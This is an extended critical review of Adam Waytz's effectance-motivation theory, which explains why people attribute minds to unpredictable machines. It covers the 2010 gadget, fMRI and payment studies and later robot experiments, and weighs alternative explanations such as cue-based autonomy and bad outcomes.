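# Adam Waytz on effectance motivation: why unpredictable machines are seen as having minds

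## The theory: seeing a mind as a way to predict and control

Effectance motivation is the drive to deal effectively with one's surroundings by understanding, predicting and controlling them. Adam Waytz, a social psychologist at Northwestern University, and several colleagues have argued that this drive is one of the main reasons people see minds in nonhuman things. An erratic machine needs explaining in a way that a predictable one does not, and people often explain its behavior as they would a person's, by what it wants or what mood it is in. In 2010 Waytz and five co-authors published the most thorough test of the idea, in which people credited unpredictable gadgets and robots with more of a mind than predictable ones.

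Waytz, Gray and colleagues (2010), in *Causes and consequences of mind perception*, point out that a car seems mindless when it responds predictably to its driver, but can seem to have a mind of its own when it lurches forward during braking or stalls on starting. Nicholas Epley, a behavioral scientist at the University of Chicago who once taught Waytz, uses nearly the same example in Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*. He says that a driver whose car starts goes about the day and infers nothing about the car, but gets angry at it if it won't start. Both examples are about how drivers see their cars, so they hold whether or not cars have minds.

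In this literature, anthropomorphism means attributing humanlike mental states, such as beliefs, intentions and feelings, to something nonhuman. Mind perception is the wider term for judging that any entity, including another person, has mental capacities. These capacities fall along two dimensions: agency, the capacity to think, plan and intend, and experience, the capacity to feel. A driver who says the car is refusing to start because it hates the cold attributes both agency (refusing) and experience (hating) to it. Mentalizing is reasoning about what another being thinks, wants or feels, which presupposes that the being has a mind.

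### Three causes of anthropomorphism

The psychologist Robert White coined the term "effectance motivation" in 1959, in a paper on competence. Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007) applied it to anthropomorphism in *On seeing human*, where they wanted to explain why the same person humanizes some things but not others, and only on some occasions. They proposed three causes, including effectance.

Another cause is elicited agent knowledge, the knowledge about humans that comes to mind, and seems to fit, when someone thinks about a nonhuman thing. People know humans better than anything else and reason from that knowledge, so anything that brings it to mind, such as a face or a voice, should increase anthropomorphism. The remaining cause is sociality motivation, the drive for social contact. People who lack human company should see their pets and possessions as more human, and there is decent evidence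 that they do. *Reminders of Social Connection Can Attenuate Anthropomorphism* reports a direct replication of the link between loneliness and anthropomorphism with 178 participants, and also reports that reminding people of a close, supportive relationship weakened their tendency to anthropomorphize.

Unlike the other two, effectance depends on how the thing behaves and on how much the observer needs to know what it will do next. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, a framework for research on human–robot interaction, lists anxiety about an uncertain agent and the importance of predicting its behavior as conditions that should raise effectance.

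A robot vacuum cleaner shows how the predictions differ. Painting eyes on it should make people see more of a mind in it, whatever route it takes across the floor. A lonely owner should see more of a mind in it than a sociable owner does, even if it follows the same path every day. Effectance predicts that, even if the robot's appearance and the owner's loneliness stay the same, the owner will see more of a mind in it when its route becomes erratic, and less after discovering that a loose wheel is the cause.

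The two motives may also lead people to attribute different kinds of mind. *Two motivations for two dimensions of mind* (2011) treats affiliation and effectance as established causes of mind attribution and, as its title suggests, examines how they map onto agency and experience. A difference would make sense, because someone trying to predict a machine mostly needs to know its intentions, while someone who wants company cares more about its feelings.

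### Hume, Heider and Dennett

Waytz (2013), in *Making Meaning by Seeing Human*, finds the core of the idea in David Hume. In *The Natural History of Religion* (1757), Hume traced belief in gods to people's "absolute ignorance of causes" and their anxiety about the future. People cannot see what governs their fortunes, so they imagine invisible powers with thoughts, passions, and sometimes human limbs. Hume's account needs both ignorance and anxiety, because someone who does not know the cause of an event but has no stake in it can leave it unexplained.

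Waytz keeps these two conditions but thinks Hume overstated his case in claiming a "universal tendency among mankind to conceive all beings like themselves". Nearly everyone can think about minds, but Waytz holds that people extend this capacity to nonhuman things only when something triggers them to. Epley has the same objection and returns to the car example: one day the driver simply presses the pedal, and another day the driver pats the dashboard and pleads. If people humanized everything all the time, an experimenter would have no reason to expect a difference between a reliable gadget and an erratic one. On Waytz's view, people should be more likely to see a mind in the erratic one.

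Justin Barrett, a cognitive scientist of religion, proposed a rival theory that stays closer to Hume's view of the tendency as universal. He argued that humans have a "hyperactive agency detection device", a bias toward detecting agents from slight cues, which evolved because missing a real predator is more dangerous than fleeing from an imaginary one. Willard and Russell-Wilks (2025), in *Belief as explanation*, argue that almost 30 years of research have produced no good evidence for the bias, and that people faced with ambiguous cues are if anything slow to assume an agent. Their alternative is close to effectance. They propose that people turn to mental states when they want to explain something important and have no simpler causal explanation.

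Their claim that this kind of reasoning is slow and effortful seems shaky. Waytz reports that adults distracted by another task become more willing to accept purposeful explanations of nature, such as that the sun radiates in order to nurture life. Young children and people with Alzheimer's disease also tend to accept such explanations. At least some purposeful explanations therefore look like an easy fallback for people who cannot work out a better one. Waytz's account does not depend on whether the reasoning takes effort, since it concerns what triggers the reasoning.

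In 1944, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short animation of geometric shapes moving around a screen. By Waytz's account, all but one of the 30 participants described a human drama in which each shape had its own intentions, motives and feelings. Heider later wrote that the film is "a chaos of juxtaposed items" when seen purely as movement, but that a unified structure appears once viewers read motives into it.

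This may support the effectance account less than it seems to. As Willard and Russell-Wilks object, Heider and Simmel deliberately made the shapes move like agents, and later researchers found that viewers stopped seeing agents when those movement cues were changed or removed. The participants also didn't believe that a triangle was alive and in love. On this reading, they were describing the scene they thought the experimenters meant to portray. The film shows how well mental terms organize complicated movement, but not whether people use those terms because they are confused, since the way the shapes move would prompt them anyway.

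The philosopher Daniel Dennett described the same habit of mind as a method of prediction, which he called the intentional stance. The observer treats an object as a rational agent and works out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, and what it ought to want. The observer then predicts that the object will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Someone playing against a chess program can do this without knowing its code. If they assume that the program wants to win and sees an undefended queen, they can predict that it will probably take the queen.

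Waytz cites Dennett in support, but Dennett explains how treating a thing as rational can yield predictions, while Waytz explains when people feel moved to treat it that way. People may feel moved to do so even when it doesn't help them predict. Treating a chess program as rational works because its moves serve the goal of winning. When a car stalls because its fuel pump is failing, the stalling serves no goal, so a driver who asks what the car wants will learn very little. Yet this is the kind of situation in which effectance motivation should push people hardest toward asking.

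### Why a mind would help

Waytz concedes that it is not completely clear why thinking of a thing as human should make it easier to understand, but he offers three mechanisms that could operate together. An office printer that jams on some mornings and not on others can illustrate all three.

In pattern completion, people see connections between events that may be unrelated. Waytz draws here on experiments by Jennifer Whitson and Adam Galinsky, who made some participants feel a lack of control, either by giving them random feedback on a task or by having them write about a time when they lacked control. Those participants were more likely than others to perceive stable patterns in the stock market and to see objects in images of fuzzy dots. Similarly, once a printer's owner decides that it resents deadlines, scattered paper jams seem to form a pattern, and the owner overlooks the mornings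 when it worked. But the people who saw objects in the dots did not credit the dots with intentions, so pattern completion explains why people look for order better than it explains why they see a mind behind it.

Information seeking comes closer to explaining that. Knowing what an agent wants or intends helps predict what it will do next. An owner who concludes that the printer "doesn't like" thick paper can predict that it will work better with thin paper, and then test this. The prediction may be correct for purely mechanical reasons.

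Waytz's remaining mechanism is induction from the familiar to the unfamiliar. The owner knows nothing about feed rollers but a great deal about people, especially themselves. People balk when they are overworked, so the owner infers that the printer may need a rest. Children in industrialized cities reason about animals in the same way, attributing human capacities to them until they understand biology better. Waytz told Live Science, in *The Real Reason We Dress Pets Like People*, that people can make sense of an unpredictable thing, such as a faulty computer or a sour economy, by treating it like something familiar. This mechanism draws on the same knowledge of people that the 2007 theory lists as a separate cause. The causes are therefore less independent than they look in a list, since people motivated by effectance to find an explanation take much of its content from agent knowledge.

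All three mechanisms concern understanding and prediction more than control. Willard and Russell-Wilks partly address control with the example of weather. People who believe that anger caused a storm can also believe that they might end it, or prevent another, by keeping the angry party happy. More generally, people can try to appease or bargain with anything they think has a mind. The driver who pleads with the dashboard is attempting the same thing, whether or not the driver expects it to work.

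### Marbles and dogs

Two experiments from before 2010 tested parts of this directly. Earlier work on perceived agency had mostly used figures on flat displays. In *The role of control in attributing intentional agency to inanimate objects* (2003), Johnson and Barrett, who also proposed the agency detection device, used marbles that people could move with an electromagnet. Some participants operated the magnet and others had no control over it. All of them then described the marbles, and the experimenters coded the descriptions for anthropomorphic language. Participants who operated the magnet rarely attributed intentions to the marbles, while those without control used intentional language significantly more often.

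Waytz thinks that people who controlled the marbles could predict them and so needed no further cause, while the others had to find one and placed it in the marbles themselves. That is plausible, but the people who operated the magnet also knew what was moving the marbles. That knowledge alone could explain the result, without any frustrated wish for mastery. What people say is also weak evidence of what they believe, since someone may say that a marble "wants" to reach the edge simply because that is the shortest description available. Nor does control always have the expected effect. *Determinism and attributions of consciousness* predicted that people would attribute less consciousness to a humanlike system when it was controllable, but did not find this. Describing the system as deterministic did lower the attributions, in three studies.

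The other experiment varied predictability itself. Epley, Waytz, Akalis and colleagues (2008) used a questionnaire to measure how much participants generally desire control, then showed them a video of two dogs, one moving fairly predictably and the other fairly unpredictably. Participants rated the unpredictable dog higher on humanlike characteristics, and those with a strong desire for control anthropomorphized both dogs more than other participants did.

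A stalling car is unwelcome as well as unpredictable, and bad outcomes alone seem to make people more likely to see a mind. Waytz describes money games run by Carey Morewedge in which participants who lost or received an unfair share were more likely to think their opponent was an intentional agent rather than a mindless computer. The dog video avoids this problem because a wandering dog does the viewer no harm, so disappointment is unlikely to explain the higher ratings.

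The finding about desire for control is harder to interpret. If people who crave control anthropomorphize to explain what puzzles them, they should anthropomorphize more than other people mainly when rating the unpredictable dog. An effect on both dogs fits the theory, since any animal is somewhat unpredictable, but it fits equally well with the possibility that these people give higher ratings to everything. Using dogs is also a problem because dogs do have intentions, and a dog that keeps changing direction may be giving viewers fair evidence of them. Viewers who rate that dog as having more of a mind could be reading its behavior correctly, which is much less likely with an unpredictable alarm clock.

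## The 2010 studies: surveys, experiments and brain scans

*Making sense by making sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010) reports six studies. Most were about computers, gadgets and robots, which don't raise the difficulty that dogs do. Carey Morewedge, who had run the money games, was on the team, as were Epley and Cacioppo. Waytz's 2013 chapter describes all six studies but gives only the direction of each result, not its size, so it is a better guide to what the designs can establish than to how much unpredictability matters.

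### Computers that malfunction

The simplest of the six studies was a survey in which participants reported how often their personal computers malfunctioned and how much they thought those computers had minds. The more often a computer malfunctioned, the more mental states its owner attributed to it. Waytz thinks this is probably because a malfunction makes people want an explanation.

A strength of the survey is that it covered machines people owned and relied on. Someone who has lost an evening's work to a crash has good reason to want to know whether it will happen again. But the result is a correlation, and it could have other explanations. People who already think of their laptop as temperamental may remember more of its failures, or count a slow start as a failure when another owner would not. People who know little about computers may both run into more trouble and have fewer mechanical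 explanations for it. A crash is also a bad outcome, and Morewedge's games suggest that bad outcomes encourage people to see a mind even when nothing puzzling has happened.

Quartz, drawing on Epley's work, describes a survey of nearly 900 listeners to the American radio show *Car Talk*. They tended to attribute personalities to cars that needed more unexpected repairs, as effectance theory predicts. But how much they liked the car mattered more than how reliable it was or how long they had owned it. Listeners to a program about cars are not typical drivers, but the result suggests that outside the laboratory, affection can easily outweigh unreliability as a reason people see personality in a machine they have lived with for years.

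### Predictable and unpredictable gadgets

In three further studies, the researchers varied how predictable the machines were. Participants evaluated gadgets and robots, some predictable and some unpredictable, and in all three studies they attributed more mental states to the unpredictable ones. They evaluated the gadgets from descriptions, according to *The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic*.

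One of the gadgets was Clocky, an alarm clock on wheels that rolls away when its owner presses the snooze button. According to Quartz, the researchers told some participants that Clocky was very predictable and that an owner could program it to run away. They told others that it was inherently unpredictable and would either run away or jump on top of the owner. Participants then rated how much Clocky had "a mind of its own" and could "experience feelings". Those who had read about the unpredictable version rated it as having more of a mind.

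This design addresses most of the survey's problems. Participants had no history with the clock to misremember, and their skill with machines should not have affected which description they received. The unpredictable Clocky would still get its owner out of bed, so disappointment is a less likely explanation than it is for a crashing computer.

The descriptions may have differed in more than predictability, though. Telling people that they can program a clock gives them control over it, which matters little for the theory because it treats prediction and control as parts of the same drive. But it also reminds people that the clock is a machine carrying out instructions. Given the earlier findings on determinism, some of the gap between the two Clockys could have arisen because the predictable one seemed especially mechanical, rather than because people needed to understand the unpredictable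 one.

The wording of the ratings is a bigger worry. People say a shopping cart that veers to the left "has a mind of its own" without claiming that it has a mental life. A participant who has just read that Clocky is unpredictable, and then agrees that it has a mind of its own, may only be repeating the description. The question about feelings is much harder to take as an idiom, but people may still answer playfully when a psychologist asks about an alarm clock's feelings.

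### The brain scans

The researchers therefore also looked for evidence that did not depend on what participants said. In one of the three studies, participants evaluated the gadgets inside a functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scanner. fMRI tracks changes in blood oxygen, which follow changes in the activity of nearby neurons by a few seconds. The signal from a region reveals little by itself, so the researchers compared the signal when participants evaluated unpredictable gadgets with the signal when they evaluated predictable ones. Both tasks involve taking in a description and making a judgment, so the activity they share should cancel out, leaving whatever the unpredictability added.

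Hortensius, Kent and colleagues (2021) report in *Exploring the relationship between anthropomorphism and theory‐of‐mind in brain and behaviour* that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower part of the frontal lobes near the midline, was more active for the unpredictable gadgets. Parts of the medial prefrontal cortex belong to what neuroscientists call the theory-of-mind network, along with the precuneus and the temporoparietal junction on each side. These regions reliably become more active when people work out what someone else believes or wants.

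Epley told Chicago Booth that the findings suggest that seeing a mind in a thing "may not be mere metaphor". If he is right, people who say that a gadget such as an alarm clock has a mind of its own are thinking about it somewhat as they think about a person, even though it has no mind.

The scans support this only indirectly. Earlier research had established that mentalizing activates the region. Epley's conclusion requires the opposite step, from activity in the region to mentalizing, which neuroscientists call reverse inference. How far that step is justified depends on how often the region is active when people are doing something else. In terms of odds:

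odds of mentalizing, given activity = prior odds of mentalizing × P(activity | mentalizing) / P(activity | no mentalizing)

Suppose a region responds in 80% of tasks that involve mentalizing and in 40% of tasks that do not. A response is then twice as likely when a task involves mentalizing, so seeing one raises the probability of mentalizing from 50% to about 67%. If the region responded in only 10% of the other tasks, a response would be eight times as likely with mentalizing, and the same scan would be much better evidence, raising the probability from 50% to about 89%.

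The ventromedial prefrontal cortex responds to several kinds of thought, including thoughts about oneself. In their review of mind perception, published the same year as the gadget studies, Waytz and colleagues describe research in which the region responded more when people considered their present preferences than their future ones. It also responded differently when people thought about their own preferences and when they thought about another person's. A participant who learns that a clock might jump on them could well start thinking about whether they would like that. They would have less reason to do so with the predictable clock, so comparing the two clocks would not remove this activity. Participants may also have used themselves as a model for the clock, in which case thinking about themselves was part of how they imagined its mind. Researchers cannot tell from the scan which of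 these happened.

Uncertainty itself could also explain the brain activity. Neuroscience News reports University of Pennsylvania research on the dorsal medial prefrontal cortex, a key mentalizing region higher up in the same part of the brain. The research suggests that scientists may have attributed this region's activity to social thinking alone because social situations tend to be more uncertain than others. If the same were true of the ventromedial part, the 2010 result would be in doubt, because the study compared unpredictable gadgets with predictable ones. The two areas are distinct, so the Pennsylvania work is a reason for caution but does not overturn the result.

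Researchers do not know very well what these regions compute. Kim, Theriault and Young (2024) point out that the theory-of-mind network at least partly overlaps with the default mode network, which is active at rest and which many researchers think helps generate an internal model of the world. An erratic clock is harder to model than a regular one, even if the model does not attribute a mind to it.

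Hortensius and colleagues also looked for a link between anthropomorphism and the network in their own data. They pooled scans of 108 people watching *Partly Cloudy*, a Pixar short about a stork and the cloud that makes the babies it delivers, and compared scenes that prompt mentalizing with scenes of characters in pain. The participants had completed a questionnaire on how much mind they generally attribute to animals, natural things and technology. The researchers found no consistent relationship between these scores and activity in the network. The gadget study compared two kinds of gadget rather than two kinds of person, so this result is not a failed replication of it. Almost anyone watching the film will think about the characters' feelings, which may also have left little room for differences between viewers. Still, finding no link at all would be a little surprising if anthropomorphism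 were simply ordinary mentalizing aimed at a nonhuman target.

The scans make it less likely that participants were only repeating an idiom, since the unpredictable gadgets changed how their brains handled the task. They modestly support the ratings, but would be weak evidence of mentalizing on their own.

### Unpredictability as a cue

Even if participants did see more of a mind in the unpredictable gadgets, they may not have done so because they wanted to understand or control them. Unpredictable behavior may simply look like the behavior of something that makes its own choices. An observer with no interest in predicting a pendulum or a cat could still guess that the cat has a mind because it does not keep repeating the same movement.

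Popular accounts of the research often give this explanation without distinguishing it from effectance. Chicago Booth says that people anthropomorphized erratic products perhaps because the behavior "seemed almost human", and Quartz says that people are unpredictable, so an unpredictable object reminds us of them. The 2007 theory also contains a version of this explanation. According to *The Impact of Human–Robot Synchronization on Anthropomorphization*, Epley and his co-authors suggested that unpredictability makes an agent seem autonomous. Autonomy is characteristic of humans, so it encourages people to attribute other human qualities to the agent. The review by Waytz and colleagues lists unpredictability as a characteristic of the thing perceived, although it explains the effect by the perceiver's need for control.

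There is good evidence that people treat randomness as a sign of choice. In *Mistaking Randomness for Free Will*, Ebert and Wegner (2011) asked 299 people online to watch small triangles and imagine that the triangles were aliens on another planet. Each triangle went through seven rounds of nine actions: three moves forward, two left turns, two right turns and two rests. One kind of alien repeated the same sequence in every round, while the other shuffled the order each time, so both kinds moved, turned and rested equally often. On a five-point scale of how freely the alien was choosing its behavior, the random alien averaged 3.36 and the repetitive one 2.76, a fairly large gap of about 0.7 standard deviations.

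A defender of effectance could reply that the random alien was also harder to predict, and so gave viewers more reason to look for an explanation. In another of Ebert and Wegner's experiments, 249 students pressed P or Q on a keyboard 100 times, as prompted on the screen. The prompts alternated for some students and came at random for others. Students with random prompts felt they had chosen more freely (3.81 against 3.41), although the prompts determined every key in both groups. This result is harder to explain by effectance, because it is difficult to see how a need to predict and control a puzzling object could make people feel freer themselves.

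Viewers judged the random alien freer and more thoughtful about its behavior, but not significantly more alive, conscious, intelligent or human. Randomness seems to have given the impression that the alien was making choices, without giving much of an impression that it had a mind more broadly. If the ratings of Clocky's feelings rose along with its other ratings, that would be somewhat hard to explain by unpredictability alone. But reading about an alarm clock differs too much from watching a triangle for the comparison to settle the question.

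### Paying people to predict a robot

The payment study separated the motive from the cue by changing how much people wanted to predict a robot without changing what the robot did. Participants watched videos of the robot, and the researchers randomly assigned them to receive either money for predicting its behavior or no money. All of them then rated the robot. Those offered money anthropomorphized it more. An appearance of agency in the robot's movements cannot explain the difference, because the payment did not affect how the robot moved.

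Participants rated nonanthropomorphic characteristics as well as anthropomorphic ones, which guards against the problem of generous raters in the dog study. Hortensius and colleagues describe nonanthropomorphic items from a questionnaire Waytz developed with Epley and Cacioppo, such as how durable, useful or lethargic a thing is. If payment merely made people give higher ratings, the nonanthropomorphic ratings should rise too. Waytz reports the increase for anthropomorphism.

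This seems to me the most informative of the six designs, but it leaves at least one other explanation open. People with money at stake probably watch more closely, so they might notice more of the hesitations and turns that make a robot look alive. Those movements would then explain the effect, with payment only directing attention to them. Researchers could control for this by paying another group to do something equally demanding that doesn't require prediction, such as counting the robot's turns. If that group anthropomorphized the robot just as much, attention would be the better explanation.

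Money is also an imperfect stand-in for effectance. White meant a drive that people satisfy for its own sake, as when a child plays with a light switch, but someone working for a payment may want only the payment. The study tested only prediction and gave participants no chance to control the robot.

The motive can increase anthropomorphism, but it may not have done so in the gadget experiments, where the motive and the cue were both present. An experiment could vary both by showing predictable and unpredictable robots to people with and without a reason to predict them. If effectance is at work, unpredictability should increase anthropomorphism more among people who have a reason, whereas if unpredictability is only a cue, the increase should be about the same in both groups.

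### Does it help?

The remaining study tested whether seeing a mind in something satisfies the need that prompted it. Participants watched short films of a set of animated shapes, a puppy, a mobile alarm clock and a humanoid robot. The researchers told them to write about two of these as if they were human and about the other two objectively. After writing about each one, participants rated how well they understood it and how well they felt they could predict it. These ratings measured perceived mastery, and participants reported more of it for the things they had humanized.

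Each participant wrote in both styles, so general differences in confidence between people cannot explain the result. Describing the robot in human terms, such as saying it is shy and wants to make friends, may have raised people's sense of mastery. But describing its movements objectively may instead have lowered it, because this is hard to do and may show people how little they know about what causes the movements. Adding a group that watched the films without writing would help show which happened.

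Other researchers have sometimes stated the result more strongly than Waytz does. Hortensius and colleagues write that anthropomorphism "fulfils this need" to understand and predict, which is accurate if the need is for a feeling of understanding. Waytz calls the evidence preliminary and says it is unclear whether anthropomorphism provides real mastery or only "illusions of control". He asks whether someone who anthropomorphizes a chess computer is more likely to beat it, and whether treating the stock market as an intentional agent helps anyone master it.

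Waytz cites research showing that people who read descriptions of the stock market in human terms become more likely to expect its current trend to continue. He connects this with beliefs about skill. Intentional action often suggests skill, and people expect a skilled performer to keep performing well. An investor who reads that the market is "fighting its way back" may therefore feel better able to predict it, even though the phrase contains no information about tomorrow's prices.

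Humanizing might help more when the target behaves as a person would. In a second experiment by Hortensius and colleagues, 311 people rated the characters in a short film as they watched. Those who anthropomorphized the characters more during the film also scored higher on understanding and predicting what the characters would do, while a general disposition to anthropomorphize made no difference. The scores came from ratings made during the film, so they too may partly reflect a feeling of understanding. Animators also design film characters to act on humanlike wishes and fears, so viewers are right to interpret them that way.

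Whether people gain real mastery therefore probably depends on the machine. Dennett's method works on a chess program. But if Clocky really did choose at random between running away and jumping on its owner, no belief about its mind could help the owner guess which it would do next, however well they felt they understood it.

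## Later tests with robots and people

In 2011 Eyssel, Kuchenbrandt and Bobinger presented a robot as either predictable or unpredictable and varied whether participants expected to interact with it. This design came close to separating the effect of needing to predict an erratic machine from the effect of the impression that it makes its own choices.

The researchers found that expecting to interact with the unpredictable robot increased anthropomorphism, as effectance theory predicts. Someone who will soon meet an erratic robot has a practical reason to wonder what it will do, and someone who only hears about it does not. If unpredictability were only a cue, expecting a meeting should make no difference, because the robot behaves the same either way. An upcoming meeting is also closer than a cash payment to what White had in mind, since people want such meetings to go well for their own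 sake.

An upcoming meeting creates a need to predict, but people also tend to think of anyone they are about to meet as a social partner and to hope for the best. Participants who expected to meet the unpredictable robot also accepted it more, which is slightly surprising if they mainly felt unsure what it would do. Hopefulness could have raised both ratings. But it should do the same for a predictable robot, so the strongest evidence for effectance would be that expecting a meeting raises the ratings more when the robot is unpredictable.

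### Unpredictability and lack of control

Waytz treats prediction and control as parts of one drive, but a person can have one without the other. A passenger on a driverless airport train knows where it will stop but has no control over it. A music player on shuffle is unpredictable, but the listener can skip a song or turn the player off. The music player should seem to have more of a mind than the train if people see minds in machines because they cannot predict them, and less of one if the reason is that they cannot control them.

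The marble experiment cannot settle this, because the people who controlled the marbles could also predict them.

Dayle David's 2022 doctoral thesis at Université Côte d'Azur, listed in Ouvrir la Science's *Thesis open science prizes*, concerns whether anthropomorphism compensates for a lack of control, with social robots as its case. If it does, the lack of control need not come from the robot. People who have just written about a time when they felt helpless, as some of Whitson and Galinsky's participants did, should see more of a mind even in a robot that gives the same greeting every morning. If only the robot's unpredictability matters, feeling helpless should not change how they see such a robot.

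Compensation would also explain why people with a strong desire for control anthropomorphized even the predictable dog more than other people did, but so could a habit of giving high ratings.

### Bad outcomes

Unpredictable machines often cause trouble, and the trouble alone might make people see a mind in them. Losing money seemed to have this effect in Morewedge's games. Surprise does not easily explain that result, because a gain can be as surprising as a loss.

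Self-serving bias, the preference for explanations that flatter oneself, might explain Morewedge's results. Van der Woerdt and Haselager, in *When robots appear to have a mind*, describe studies in which people blamed a computer when they lost a game and took the credit when they won. They point out that people can blame a computer without believing it has a mind. But Morewedge's participants were judging whether their opponent was an agent or a mindless computer, and those who lost could have blamed either.

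Van der Woerdt and Haselager describe another study in which a robot misjudged participants' performance in a game and cost them a $20 prize. Of them, 65% held the robot morally accountable to some degree, though people might have held it just as accountable for a mistake that won them the money.

Harris, van Etten and Gimenez-Fernandez (2020), in *Exploring how harming and helping behaviors drive prediction and explanation during anthropomorphism*, compared harmful behavior with helpful behavior. They made short animations in which one shape tried to do something, such as climb a staircase or escape from a box, while another shape either helped or got in the way. In other animations the shapes moved at random. Ninety-two people, mostly Dutch, watched 15 of these online and described what they saw. The researchers counted the words that gave the shapes a mind, a personality, humanlike actions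 or human relationships. Such words made up about 7% of the descriptions of harming, about 5% for helping, and almost none for random movement.

The gap between harming and helping is small, and some of it may come from what the animations showed. It is hard to describe a square that another shape keeps shutting in a box without saying that the square wants to get out. The researchers also counted phrases such as crying when hindered, which people have little reason to write about a scene of helping. They counted words about all the shapes, so some of the extra mental language may have described the victim rather than the culprit. Bad behavior also does not always make an agent seem to have more of a mind. Harris and colleagues cite earlier work on robots, avatars and corporations in which people attributed more humanlike qualities to agents that suffered harm, but less agency to agents that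 caused it.

The random animations are a bigger problem for effectance theory. Random movement is the hardest kind to predict, yet it prompted almost no mental language. This seems to conflict with Ebert and Wegner's finding that random aliens seemed freer than repetitive ones, but the tasks were quite different. Ebert and Wegner had told viewers to think of the triangles as aliens, while Harris and colleagues asked only for an accurate description. Perhaps unpredictability makes something seem freer when people already think of it as an agent, but does not make them see aimless movement as an agent. People would already have seen Clocky and the robots in the 2010 studies as agents because they had obvious purposes.

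Harris and colleagues also asked participants how likely the shapes were to help or hinder others in future. Participants rated future helping as slightly more likely than future harming, at 2.69 against 2.61 on a five-point scale. The researchers interpret this as the opposite of the pattern for explanations, with helping now producing more anthropomorphism. That interpretation seems a stretch, because someone can expect a circle to help again because it has helped before, without thinking about its mind. These ratings are therefore weak evidence about whether a need to predict leads people to see minds.

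Their brain scans add only a little. The striatum, a region that responds to prediction errors, tended to be more active during harming than helping when the figures were computer-generated faces or greebles (artificial objects used to study visual recognition), but showed no such difference for plain shapes. The sample was only 16 people, and most of the individual comparisons were marginal.

Surprisingly good treatment can also lead people to look for motives. Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch, in *The Role of Agent's Anthropomorphism in Shaping Phantom Costs*, study the hidden risks and ulterior motives that people suspect when someone makes an unreasonably generous offer without explaining it. Earlier experiments with Nao, a small humanoid robot, had found that people are suspicious of a robot's offers too, though less than of a person's. The offer is favorable on its face, so an actual bad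 outcome cannot trigger the suspicion. People could be reacting to a bad outcome they expect, but they expect it because the offer departs from what they would normally predict.

### A robot that doesn't try

Van der Woerdt and Haselager's own experiment comes closer to holding the outcome constant. They showed 63 people videos of a Nao robot failing at seven tasks. In one task the robot was supposed to put a toy giraffe in a box, and the giraffe missed the box in both versions of the video. Half of the participants saw the robot drop the giraffe on the way, which suggested a lack of ability. The others saw it grip the giraffe properly and then throw it away, which suggested a lack of effort.

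On a five-point scale, participants gave the robot an average agency rating of 2.80 when it seemed not to try and 2.12 when it seemed unable. They also rated it higher on experience and less predictable when it seemed not to try. When the researchers controlled for predictability, the difference in experience was no longer statistically significant, and the difference in agency shrank but remained. Unpredictability may therefore explain much of the effect. Bad outcomes cannot easily explain the effect unless participants thought throwing the toy was much worse than dropping it.

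Van der Woerdt and Haselager say that this analysis does not establish cause. They measured predictability with a single question about how much the robot surprised people, which participants answered alongside the questions about the robot's mind. Some viewers may have been surprised because they decided that the robot had thrown the giraffe on purpose. If so, controlling for surprise removes part of the effect of seeing a mind and does not show why people saw one.

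Viewers may also infer from the throw itself that the robot chose not to put the toy in the box, since a robot that can grip and hurl a toy could presumably have done so. They would draw the same conclusion about a person, without feeling any special need for mastery. This could explain why some of the difference in agency remained after the researchers controlled for predictability. The researchers suggest a different explanation, that viewers identified with a robot that seemed playful or stubborn.

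The effect probably does not come from some participants rating the robot highly on everything. Participants who attributed more agency or experience to the robot were only slightly more likely to rate it highly on qualities such as strength and usefulness (correlations of 0.08 and 0.20).

The experiment was based on the psychologist Bernard Weiner's work on human failure, in which observers tend to get angry and refuse to help when they think someone didn't try. Participants reacted only partly this way to the robot. When it seemed not to try, they blamed it somewhat more than when it seemed unable (2.04 against 1.55) and were more disappointed in it, but they were no angrier and no less willing to help it. On the individual questions about the robot, they chose the lowest option, typically "not at all", 26% of the time when it seemed not to try and 44% of the time when it seemed unable.

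*We Do Not Anthropomorphize a Robot Based Only on Its Cover* (2023), a review of 134 experiments, distinguishes strong from weak anthropomorphism. In the strong form, people sincerely believe that a thing has humanlike characteristics, while in the weak form they act as if it does but know that it does not. Blame without anger looks more like the weak form, although watching a video may be too remote to make anyone angry.

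### Which kind of mind

In *Two motivations for two dimensions of mind*, Waytz and Liane Young used countries to test whether people who need to predict something focus on its agency. They asked Americans to imagine working for the government and having to either predict what an enemy country would do or establish friendly relations with it. In the first experiment, 77 participants ranked six mental capacities by importance to their goal, with 1 the most important. Capacities related to agency, such as having goals, had an average rank of 2.40 among those who had to predict and 3.01 among those who had to make friends. Capacities related to experience, such as having emotions, averaged 4.60 and 3.99 respectively.

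The same preference appeared when 224 other participants divided $100 million among task forces that would assess the country's mental capacities. Those who had to predict gave about $66 million to the task forces on agency, compared with about $60 million from those who had to make friends. The difference was similar in another experiment, in which the country was China.

These tasks measure which capacities people think are useful to know about, not how much of a mind they see. In the fourth experiment, Waytz and Young asked directly how much of a mind participants saw in Iran, and the difference in agency disappeared. Participants who had thought about how to predict and outsmart Iran rated its agency at 5.38 out of 7, and those who had thought about cooperation rated it at 5.31. The experience ratings differed more, at 4.22 and 4.63, but that difference fell just short of statistical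 significance. The experiment had no group with neither goal, so the researchers could not tell whether thinking about prediction lowered these ratings or thinking about cooperation raised them.

Countries also differ from machines in that they consist of people, who make plans and have feelings, so the participants were not anthropomorphizing in the way a driver does who thinks a car is stubborn. The evidence for a preference for agency is weaker with robots. In van der Woerdt and Haselager's experiment, people who found the robot less predictable attributed more of both kinds of mind to it, and the correlation was about as strong for experience (0.60) as for agency (0.58). Van der Woerdt and Haselager add that the 2010 studies found no difference between the two dimensions either. A need to predict may direct people's attention to a machine's intentions without making them attribute more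 intention than feeling to it.

### The replication record

The 2023 review compares the three-factor theory with the mere appearance hypothesis, which is that people respond socially to a robot because it resembles a human. It concludes that the three-factor theory fits the evidence better, because people also anthropomorphize things that look nothing like humans, and may see the same robot as a person or an object depending on the situation. In one study it describes, children aged 4 to 11 attributed mental states at similar rates to a Nao robot and to a voice assistant with no humanlike body.

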